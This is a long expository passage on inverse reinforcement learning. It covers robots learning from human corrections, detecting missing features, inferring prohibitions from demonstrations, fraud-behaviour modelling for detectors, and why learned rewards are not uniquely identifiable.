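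This joint calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. Let $u$ be the person's push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimated confidence is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose that only downward force affects the height feature. A push of 3.1 units and a push of 5 units may each include 3 units of downward force and lower the arm equally. The estimate is 26 times as high for the first push, because the second wastes so much effort if its purpose was to lower the arm. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, and reduces the change in its weights accordingly.

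To calibrate this conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to push a seven-joint robot arm to change its height, its distance from them or the angle of a cup. The estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to change a feature the robot lacked still changed the known features appreciably, and the standard method would have learned from all of those changes.

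Another 12 people corrected a robot that learned as they pushed. The robot carried a cup too high above the table in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. For each error, it had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the new method ended with significantly lower regret, measured as the gap in feature totals between the ideal path and the actual one (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. A robot with no feature for height above the table cannot learn to carry the cup lower, so the method can only stop it from changing something else instead.

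*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the full joint calculation to complete demonstrations. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It considered 19 directions for $\theta$ and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled paths. Twelve people guided the arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to the table.

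The method worked as intended in both tasks. When participants tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right direction with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop, and pooling all twelve lowered the best-fitting $\beta$ from about 100 to about 1. Confidence was low in every direction when participants tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature.

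It failed when the participants had the same aim but started from a different position. Some of their paths avoided both the body and the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other participants took a short path past the laptop, and their demonstrations left the robot with low confidence. Pooling all twelve kept the confidence low, though the laptop remained the leading explanation. Given only the paths that avoided the laptop, the robot would probably have been confident in the wrong explanation.

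The same failure would occur with the driver on the three roads. A learner with only the river feature infers a $\beta$ of 1.43, compared with 2 if it had the toll feature, and a value of 1.43 is no obvious sign of a problem. Bobu and colleagues describe this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. They expect it to be worse with richer sets of features, because some combination will nearly always fit a single demonstration. Only many varied demonstrations can then rule out a wrong explanation.

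Low confidence can have causes other than a missing feature. The robot did have a feature for height, which added up the distance from the table along the whole path. The best path by this measure drops to the table immediately and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a noisy attempt at something unclear, and the robot needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the goal. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann model.

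### Asking people about features

When a robot detects that a feature may be missing, it can ask a person to teach the feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a way to do this, called a feature trace. The person moves the robot from a state where the missing feature is strongly present to one where it is nearly absent, so that the feature decreases along the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, someone could start with the arm above the laptop and draw it away. A single trace of 20 states therefore orders 190 pairs of states.

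*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account, reports that people could teach good features this way and found it intuitive. The resulting rewards generalized better than those of a deep network that learned from the raw state and the known features together. But the person must know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it separately, and the robot must detect that it should ask. If distance from the laptop already explains a correction that was really about the person's body, nothing prompts the robot to request a trace.

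A robot may also have the right feature but too little evidence about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features in the spread of the demonstrations, which the constraint on averages ignores. People who control a feature carefully tend to produce similar values each time, while a feature that they neglect varies widely. The model gives each feature its own level of attention $\beta_i$:

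$$P(\xi)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

Only the products $\beta_i\theta_i$ affect the probabilities. A product near zero could mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, or that the person cares but was busy keeping the cup upright. No analysis of the same demonstrations can distinguish these cases, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. It decides how much variation is suspicious by comparing the observed variation with simulated behaviour in which the feature did or did not affect the reward.

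In simulations with four features and ten initial demonstrations, a learner that asked about features with suspicious variation generally recovered the true reward faster than one that asked about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, their demonstrations raised its score by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The differences were statistically significant but small. The test conditions were also favourable, since the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants about all four goals beforehand.

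*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this kind of detection to guide questions that ask people to compare two behaviours. Both methods assume that the candidate list contains every relevant feature. On the three roads, checking the spread could even strengthen the wrong conclusion. The variance of $x$ is 0.095 in the record, but would be 0.222 if the driver chose at random. The driver therefore seems to be controlling $x$ carefully, and the robot would have no reason to ask about it.

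### Features from networks and language models

A neural network can instead learn the features from raw measurements, such as the positions of the arm and every object. This avoids relying on a short list of features, but the network may use anything that happens to accompany the behaviour. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which measurements matter for a given instruction. One version sets the others to zero, and another trains the network to ignore them. In tests where the true reward depended on one to five features, this method matched or outperformed a network that received the instruction but no such guidance. The researchers attribute the difference to spurious correlations that the unguided network learned.

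Language models can also propose the features themselves. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) presents ALGAE, a system that adds missing features one at a time and fits a new reward after each addition. On simple grids it recovered a single missing feature almost perfectly, and in other tests it recovered two in succession. When the researchers instead asked a language model for a complete set of features or a reward, it tended to include many irrelevant features.

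Each added feature is another possible explanation for the same few demonstrations, and a feature can also be too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore describes a system, FLEX, that makes three kinds of edit. If someone tells a robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for distance from the laptop, generalize it to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature for distance from a bowl. The robot then fits the weights to demonstrations by the maximum-entropy method, so language determines only which features are on the list.

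The researchers tested FLEX on small grids, using the language model GPT-4o. They compared it with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list and only removes features, and with a single request for a revised list. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature present | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE (adds only) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
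| Removes only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Unneeded features did less damage than narrow ones. In a test with a simulated robot arm and five successive corrections, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated unneeded features. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE and the removal method at understanding their intent. They watched a simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically.

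A spoken correction such as "I took that road because it's free" would have solved the driver's case at once by naming the missing feature, which no number of trips could do. But when FLEX generalizes from a laptop to all electronic devices, it relies on what the language model has learned about people's usual preferences, not on anything the person said. The researchers gave participants conventional goals to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study was a good test only of common preferences. They acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also discards some of what people tell it. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", it uses the sentence to decide whether the laptop belongs on the list, but not to increase its weight.

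### What fraudsters seem to prefer

An analyst studying fraud has to choose the features without being able to ask the fraudsters what they care about. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) infers a reward from fraudulent payment records at the payment company Ant International. Each action is a payment, with its card, device, amount, context and the time since the last attempt. The platform then accepts or rejects it, and the fraudster chooses the next one. The researchers use the reward to generate artificial fraud for training detectors and to point analysts to suspicious sequences.

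The reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers fixed in advance. Some describe amounts, timing and the use of cards and devices. Others combine an action with the outcome of the previous payment. One of these equals 1 when the fraudster changes cards but keeps the same device right after a rejection for risk. The learner fits the weights by matching the real fraudsters' feature averages, with a penalty on large weights and a fixed limit on their size.

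Combining two features into one can hide or distort a preference. Suppose a fraudster changes cards 90% of the time after a rejection and 10% of the time after a success. With a separate feature for each situation and a baseline that makes changing and keeping the card equally likely, the weights on changing cards are 2.197 after a rejection and −2.197 after a success. If the modeller uses only the feature "changes cards" and half the payments are rejected, the fraudster changes cards 50% of the time overall, so the weight is zero and the fraudster appears not to care. If 80% are rejected, the weight is 1.046 and the fraudster appears to like changing cards in general.

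Artificial fraud from the full method raised the main detector's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, by 0.393 percentage points. Without the combined features, the AUC fell to 0.257 points below that of a detector trained with no artificial fraud. The researchers also tried a public data set that doesn't record payment outcomes or reliable card identities, where they used 34 features of amounts, timing, merchants and locations. The reward fitted to that data therefore could not represent how fraudsters behaved after a rejection.

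The list of alternatives also affects the weights. At each step the learner considers 64 possible payments. It bases 48 of them on what fraudsters did in similar situations and assembles the other 16 more freely. Suppose the first group changes cards 90% of the time after a rejection and the second group 50%. A random choice from the full list then changes cards 80% of the time. To raise this to 90%, a maximum-entropy learner needs a weight of only 0.811, but it would need 2.197 if half the alternatives changed cards. Behaviour that nearly all fraudsters share can get a small weight because it is already common among the alternatives. The scores that analysts see are affected in the same way, since each real payment is compared with the average of the 64.

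The study does offer evidence beyond the fitted reward. In one record, the scores highlighted a run of quick retries with several cards at one amount, followed by more retries at a lower amount. The researchers turned this pattern into a fixed rule and applied it to other records, where it matched 35 of 885 sequences that ended in fraud (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%). The pattern is therefore a real warning sign, but it covers only a small part of fraud. In a 30-day trial on live payments, the artificial fraud helped two detectors find 393 more fraudulent payments and prevent another $9,738 in losses.

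These results support using the reward to predict and generate payments. They are weaker evidence about what fraudsters want, because the features describe fraudsters' moves but not their purpose. A fraudster who changes cards after a rejection may only want a payment to go through. If the platform began to block devices instead of cards, a learner with a large weight on "new card, same device" would still predict new cards on the same device, while the fraudster would probably look for another device.

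## Forbidden states and the inference of rules

Demonstrators sometimes avoid something because a rule forbids it or a wall blocks it. A driver who never enters a bus lane, for example, may have no preference about bus lanes. Papers on inferring such rules usually call them constraints, but in maximum entropy a constraint is a condition on an average. "Prohibition" is a clearer name for a rule that excludes certain states or actions. Requiring a state or action to occur zero times on average is equivalent to prohibiting it.

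### A weight of minus infinity

Suppose three equally good routes lead to work, one of which crosses a marked cell, and ten recorded trips all avoid that route. The only feature is "marked", which is 1 for the crossing route and 0 for the others. The model gives the crossing route a probability of $e^w/(e^w+2)$, which is positive for every finite weight $w$, while the observed average of the feature is zero. The gradient, observed minus expected, is therefore always negative, so gradient ascent keeps lowering $w$ without converging.

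In the limit, the crossing route has probability zero and the other two routes each have probability one half. Deleting the crossing route from the outcome space gives the same distribution. Shah and colleagues, whose method for mixed records also infers prohibitions, include this deletion from the start. They maximize entropy while matching the averages and assigning probability zero to every path that breaks a prohibition.

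Exact matching returns minus infinity after two trips as well as after ten, although ten trips are much stronger evidence of a prohibition. An indifferent driver takes each of the three routes with probability 1/3, while a driver who may not cross the cell takes each of the two open routes with probability 1/2. Ten trips that avoid the cell favour a prohibition over indifference by $(3/2)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and two such trips by only 2.25 to 1. Someone who initially thought a prohibition was a hundred times less likely than indifference would still consider indifference more likely after ten trips.

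These odds also depend on how the routes are listed. The same ten trips favour a prohibition by only 2.6 to 1 if there are ten open routes instead of two, but by 1,024 to 1 if there are two open routes and the crossing route is listed as two variants.

A finite dislike explains the trips almost as well as a prohibition does. With a weight of −3, the driver would cross the cell on 2.4% of trips, so the ten observed trips are only 1.28 times as likely under a prohibition as under this dislike. That ratio would reach 20 after about 122 trips, all avoiding the cell. A learner that allows slack infers a finite dislike anyway. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, the inferred weight is −2.25.

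The two explanations predict different behavior when roadworks close both open routes. A driver who only dislikes the marked cell crosses it to get to work, while a driver who is forbidden to cross it has no permitted route and stays at home.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and ask which prohibitions would make the demonstrations most probable. If $C$ is a set of prohibitions and $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ are demonstrations that obey it, the likelihood is

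$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ sums $e^{R(\xi)}$ over the permitted paths only. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a new prohibition can change only $Z(C)$. If the paths it excludes have a total probability of $m$ under the current model, the likelihood grows by a factor of $(1-m)^{-N}$. For the marked cell, $m$ is 1/3, which gives the factor of $(3/2)^N$ again.

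The best prohibition therefore excludes as much of the predicted behaviour as possible without excluding any demonstration. If any prohibition is allowed, the best one always bans everything the demonstrator did not do. If two trips both took the same open route, prohibiting the other two routes would multiply the likelihood by 9, while prohibiting only the marked cell would multiply it by 2.25.

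One remedy is to penalize the number of prohibitions, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does in its statement of the problem. Scobee and Sastry instead consider prohibitions that each cover a single state, action or feature. Their algorithm adds the prohibition that most raises the likelihood, recalculates the predictions, and repeats until the improvement falls below a threshold. This greedy search excludes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of prohibitions of the same size would exclude.

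They measure the improvement by how much the relative entropy between the observed and predicted paths falls. This equals $-\ln(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of the current model's predicted paths that a prohibition excludes, so their preferred threshold of 0.1 accepts a prohibition only if it excludes at least 9.5% of those paths. The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations. But if 9.5% of paths pass through a permitted state, ten demonstrations would all miss it 37% of the time, while a hundred would all miss it about once in 22,000 sets. Small sets of demonstrations should therefore produce many false prohibitions.

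In simulations on a nine-by-nine grid with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred prohibitions fitted the data closely, but many were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly found prohibitions on a feature, an action and states. It missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the goal would hardly ever make that move anyway.

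Scobee and Sastry then analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and inferred the reward by applying MaxEnt IRL to earlier walks without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also prohibited three squares outside it. It did not prohibit some of the obstacle's squares, since the other prohibitions already made people unlikely to step there.

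### Rules that a demonstrator can fail to keep

A single violation stops Scobee and Sastry's method from inferring a ban. If one trip in ten crosses the marked cell, the likelihood of the trips under a ban is zero, even if the driver crossed by mistake. From the same trips, MaxEnt IRL would give the marked cell a weight of −1.50.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compare rules in a way that allows for failures. Each candidate rule is a task specification, which divides complete paths into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A specification can depend on the order of events, as in "after stepping in water, dry off before recharging". A reward for single tiles can't express this rule unless the state also records whether the agent is wet.

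The learner treats each rule as one yes-or-no feature of the whole path. It finds the maximum causal entropy policy that satisfies the rule as often as the demonstrator did, then calculates how probable the demonstrations are under that policy. If nine of ten trips avoid the marked cell, the demonstrations are 4.5 times as probable under the policy for "avoid the marked cell" as under a policy indifferent to that cell. The one trip that enters the cell weakens the evidence for the rule but does not eliminate it.

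The researchers tested this on a grid where the agent slips to the left on one move in 32. The task was to reach a recharging tile within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if wet. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The log-likelihoods, relative to having no rule, were:

| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
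| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task made the demonstrations about 160,000 times as probable as the runner-up did. "Avoid lava" by itself did worse than no rule. This could not happen in a world without chance, where a rule that every demonstration obeys only removes alternatives. It probably happened here because an agent that cared only about avoiding lava would stay well away in case it slipped, while one heading for a recharging tile would accept some risk. The evidence for a rule also depends on which other rules it is combined with. Adding "avoid lava" lowers the score of "recharge" from 5 to 4 but raises the score of "recharge, but not while wet" from 15 to 27.

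Causal entropy matters here for the same reason as in the gamble. Given one failed demonstration and an assumed success rate of 90%, the full task was more than three times as probable as the alternatives under the causal method. An earlier version based on the entropy of whole paths ranked the full task last, below having no rule.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose the candidate rules by hand. They leave open how a learner should find candidates and what prior probability it should give each one, though they regard good priors as essential to avoid overfitting.

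### A price or a ban

The choice between a penalty and a prohibition matters when what the learner inferred is applied to a new environment. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two paths. One is worth 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other is worth 1. An optimal demonstrator takes the second. Any penalty above 1 on the unsafe state explains this choice. Suppose the learner infers a penalty of 1.5, and the paths are worth 2.5 and 0.5 in a new environment. After the penalty, the unsafe path is worth 1, which is still more than the safe path's 0.5. A prohibition would exclude the unsafe path whatever the rewards were.

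They compared the two approaches on four small grids. Learning a penalty took fewer samples, which is consistent with their upper bound on the samples needed. That bound is larger for prohibitions by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. But when they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made movement less reliable, the penalties produced unsafe policies and the prohibitions did not. Raising the reward is the very change that can make a fixed penalty too small, so the test shows that the problem can occur but not how often it would.

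Some safety rules limit an average. A city might allow each driver to use a certain road on at most one trip in ten. Yue and colleagues call this a soft constraint, and they call a limit of zero a hard constraint. If the restricted road is the quickest, the best policy that obeys the rule uses it on exactly 10% of trips. A reward can make that mixture optimal only if the restricted road and the alternative are equally good under it, and then using the restricted road on every trip is also optimal. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* to prove that in some environments, every reward consistent with a safe demonstrator also has unsafe optimal policies.

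They also tested MaxEnt IRL in a driving simulator, with demonstrators who had different goals but obeyed the same limits. The learned policies mostly avoided crashes, which also reduced the reward, but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers applied a penalty learned from left and right turns to driving straight, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

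Lindner and colleagues' own method permits any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrators', without inferring rewards. Such a policy is safe if every limit applies to an average of the listed features. The method stayed safe in the simulator but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When it could not find a permitted policy, it defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

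### Places nobody had reason to visit

Prohibitions still apply when the reward changes, which is a drawback if they are false. Maximum-entropy models give some probability to every reachable state, so prohibiting an unvisited state always improves the fit. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, counter this by using demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, but a cupboard it doesn't need for making toast may be needed for another task.

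A second task can also provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the driver has an errand for which the route across the marked cell is better than either alternative by 2 units of reward. An unrestricted driver would take that route 79% of the time, so a single errand that avoids the cell favours a prohibition by 4.7 to 1, which is stronger evidence than three trips to work combined.

Shah and colleagues' learner doesn't need to know which demonstrator had which aim. On their grid, some agents preferred grass and others preferred rock, but all had to keep out of the water. The learner sorts the paths, fits the weights, and adds prohibitions that make the full set of demonstrations more probable. In their comparison on a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, or less than one wrong cell. The error was 0.25 for a method derived from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for the neural-network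 approach of *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

The learner found the water but also prohibited ordinary cells that neither type had visited. Over 50 repetitions, it found 95.5% of the real prohibitions, and about 13% of those it inferred were false. A version that fitted a single set of weights to all agents did almost as well, finding 93.5% with an error of 0.027. Separating the types therefore explains little of the advantage over the earlier methods, though pooling agents with different aims may have helped by covering more of the grid.

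The method also gave water a negative weight for both types. But once every water cell is forbidden, no permitted path contains water, so any weight on water fits equally well.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer prohibitions from safe demonstrations. They use the demonstrations to learn how actions change the state, then generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward. The demonstrator probably avoided these paths because they were forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, this method recovered prohibitions more accurately and led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets, even though those methods also used data from possibly unsafe policies. The main version assumes a known reward. If that reward omits the demonstrator's dislike of cobbles, the method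 can wrongly infer a ban on cobbled streets.

A prohibition that fits every demonstration may still cover more than the original rule. If a one-way street leads only to the marked cell, a driver who may not cross the cell will avoid the whole street. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that learners generally infer this larger set, which contains every state from which a violation has become unavoidable. Knowing the larger set makes planning a safe route easier. But if the city later builds a turning halfway along the street, the learner will still treat the first half as forbidden, even though it is now safe. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under different dynamics and keeping only the prohibitions common to all of them.

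## When every state has its own feature

Many of the wrong inferences so far came from a feature list that was too short or too coarse. A modeller can avoid choosing features by giving every combination of state and action its own weight, or by training a neural network that can represent almost any reward. Either method can reproduce the demonstrator's choices exactly, but many rewards now fit those choices, and they can imply completely different behaviour in a different environment.

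### A weight for every state and action

With a separate feature for each state-action pair, the feature expectations show how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. A model that matches them reproduces the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator visits. For the driver who avoids tolls but seems to like rivers, three separate road weights would give the correct share of trips on all three roads. A fourth road would need a fourth weight, though, and the existing trips contain no evidence about that weight's value.

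Even unlimited data on every state would leave the reward undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator who follows a maximum causal entropy policy $\pi$ with discount factor $\gamma$, and a learner who knows both the policy and the dynamics perfectly. They prove that, for any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

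produces exactly that policy.

If $v$ is the demonstrator's actual value function, the formula is a rearrangement of the soft Bellman equations, in which $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. But any other $v$ works too. Using $v$ as the value of the next state gives $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Because the action probabilities sum to 1, $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}=v(s)$, so $v$ satisfies the equations and the resulting policy is $\pi$.

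Counting gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions, a reward has 400 entries. The policy has only 300 independent entries, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers in the reward, one for each state. Economists knew this before machine learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002 on models of sequential choice.

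Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the simplest of these rewards, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. A driver who turns towards the river 80% of the time then gets a reward of −0.223 for that turn and −1.609 for the other. Under this reward, the driver values each turn for its own sake, regardless of where it leads. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that fitting action probabilities directly, without a reward, is equivalent to IRL with rewards of this kind. With an unrestricted reward, IRL can therefore amount to copying the demonstrator.

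### Two explanations for a left turn

Suppose that at a junction, turning left (action $a$) leads to the river road (state 1) and turning right (action $b$) leads to the inland road (state 2). The driver turns left on 80% of trips. A reward of ln 4 for turning left would explain this, and so would a reward of ln 4 for reaching the river road. Without discounting, either reward makes turning left ln 4 better than turning right, so both predict left turns on 80% of trips.

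Now suppose that roadworks swap the destinations, so that turning left leads inland. A driver who likes left turns still turns left 80% of the time, while a driver who likes the river does so only 20% of the time. Other rewards combine the two explanations:

| Reward for turning left | Reward for the river road | Left turns on the original map | Left turns after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.773 | −1.386 | 80% | 98.5% |
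| 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 20% |

The forecast after the swap can be any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and more trips on the original map would not narrow the range. A learner will still produce a forecast, but the number it picks from that range comes from a convention, not from the driver. If the learner starts with all weights at zero and follows the gradient, it raises the weights on "left" and "river" equally and predicts 50%. Choosing the reward with the smallest sum of squares gives the same forecast. Economists often set the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. If a driver has only one action on each road, this convention sets the roads' rewards to zero and leaves only the liking for left turns, so the forecast is 80%.

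*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses least squares to select one reward from the compatible set and gives finite-sample guarantees on how accurately a learner can estimate that reward. The demonstrator's own reward may be a different member of the set.

### Potential shaping

The ambiguity is closely related to potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be a reward that can also depend on the next state, and let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, called a potential. The shaped reward is

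$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. Only the potential at the start remains, or the potentials at the start and the end if the path is finite. The total reward of every path between the same two states therefore changes by the same amount, and the choice among those paths stays the same.

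In the junction example, we can shape the reward for turning left by giving the river road a potential of −ln 4. This subtracts ln 4 from the reward when the driver enters the river road and adds it back when the driver leaves. Shaping therefore leaves each route's total reward unchanged, both before and after the destinations swap.

On the original map, every left turn enters the river road, so a penalty for entering the road has the same effect as a penalty for turning left. If the learner assigns the penalty to the turn, it cancels the reward for turning left. Only the offsetting reward of ln 4 on the river road remains, so the learned reward favors the river road instead of left turns.

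Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a change to the reward a redistribution if it alters the reward for particular next states but keeps each action's expected reward the same. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Whether a change keeps expected rewards the same depends on where the actions lead, so a change that preserves the ranking on one map can alter it on another.

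### Separate weights for the world's roads

The ambiguity may not matter if the map stays the same. Suppose a learner has a separate weight for every road, and someone adds 2 to the reward of every road into a district and subtracts 2 from every road out. Routes that pass through the district keep the same total reward. Routes that end there all gain 2, so their ranking doesn't change either. Nobody could detect the change from records of trips between known places, and it wouldn't affect any route recommendation.

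The Google Maps study shows how useful road-specific weights can be in this setting. Its researchers wanted a reward instead of a policy because one set of road rewards works for every destination, whereas a table of action probabilities would need a separate entry for each destination. For driving in the nine metropolitan areas, MaxEnt IRL gave these results with different kinds of reward:

| Reward function | Routes predicted exactly | Average log-probability of the actual route |
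|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of shared features | 45.2% | −4.44 |
| Neural network | 45.4% | −3.73 |
| A parameter for each road | 49.2% | −26.75 |
| Neural network and a parameter for each road | 50.1% | −2.89 |

Nearly all of the improvement in exact predictions came from the road-specific parameters, while the neural network alone added only 0.2 percentage points. But with road-specific parameters alone, the model assigned extremely low probabilities to the actual routes. A reward that works well for picking the best route can therefore still be very bad at describing how choices vary.

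*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports a worldwide gain of 15.9% for driving and a gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers. Counting exact matches is a sensible test for a navigation service, but it shows little about why people choose a road. The trips came from people using the app's navigation at the time, so a road's weight may partly reflect how often the app had recommended it. The weights could also mislead if the city built a new bridge into the district whose access roads carry the arbitrary bonus of 2. There would be no trips over the bridge from which to learn its own parameter. If the model instead estimated the bridge's reward from general features, the bridge would lack the bonus and look 2 units worse than the existing roads.

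### Evidence from a second map

Observing the same driver before and after the swap would show how much the driver in the junction example values turning left and how much they value the river road. Let $c$ be the reward for turning left and $d$ the reward for the river road. The log-odds of turning left are $c+d$ on the original map and $c-d$ after the swap. If the driver turns left on 80% of trips before and 60% after, the log-odds are 1.386 and 0.405, so $c$ is 0.896 and $d$ is 0.490, which means the driver values turning left somewhat more than taking the river road.

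Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two demonstrators share the same reward but have different dynamics or discount factors, and the learner knows both policies. The reward is then unique up to an added constant, if any reward fits both, provided that the environments are "value-distinguishing". With discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and dynamics $P$ and $\tilde P$, this means that the equation

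$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a change in reward that has no effect on behaviour in one of the environments. The condition ensures that no change except a constant goes unnoticed in both.

Different discount factors can work because they change how much later rewards count. If the river road's reward arrives one step after the turn, the log-odds are $c+\gamma d$, and two known values of $\gamma$ again give two equations. This is hard to arrange with people, because the modeller would need two drivers who want the same things but have different, known discount factors.

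A second map that barely differs from the first also helps little. Suppose that after a small change, turning left leads to the river road 90% of the time and inland otherwise, while turning right does the reverse. The log-odds become $c+0.8d$, so the learner must multiply the difference between the two observed log-odds by five to find $d$. Consider a driver who cares only about turning left and does so 80% of the time on both maps. If sampling error makes the observed share on the second map 78%, the learner infers a reward of 0.60 for the river road when the true reward is zero. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

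The choice of map also matters when states share features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. Demonstrations in one grid recover a reward that works in both, but demonstrations in the other leave an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. The layout matters because it determines which differences in feature totals the available paths can produce.

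### Rewards that depend only on the state

A modeller with only one map can make the reward unique by ruling out some explanations in advance. If the reward may depend on the road but not on the turn, the junction data imply that the river road is worth ln 4 more than the inland road. The reward is unique only because of this assumption, and data that contradict it may appear only later. For example, no reward of this kind fits a driver who turns left on 80% of trips both before and after the swap.

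Even requiring the reward to depend only on the state doesn't always make it unique up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the demonstrator can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If the result of every action is deterministic, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The same holds for random results if the available actions are varied enough.

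A road network in which drivers always alternate between streets and junctions fails this test, because a modeller could add 1 to the reward of every street and subtract $1/\gamma$ from that of every junction without changing any driver's choices. A street on which drivers can either wait or move on would link the two groups.

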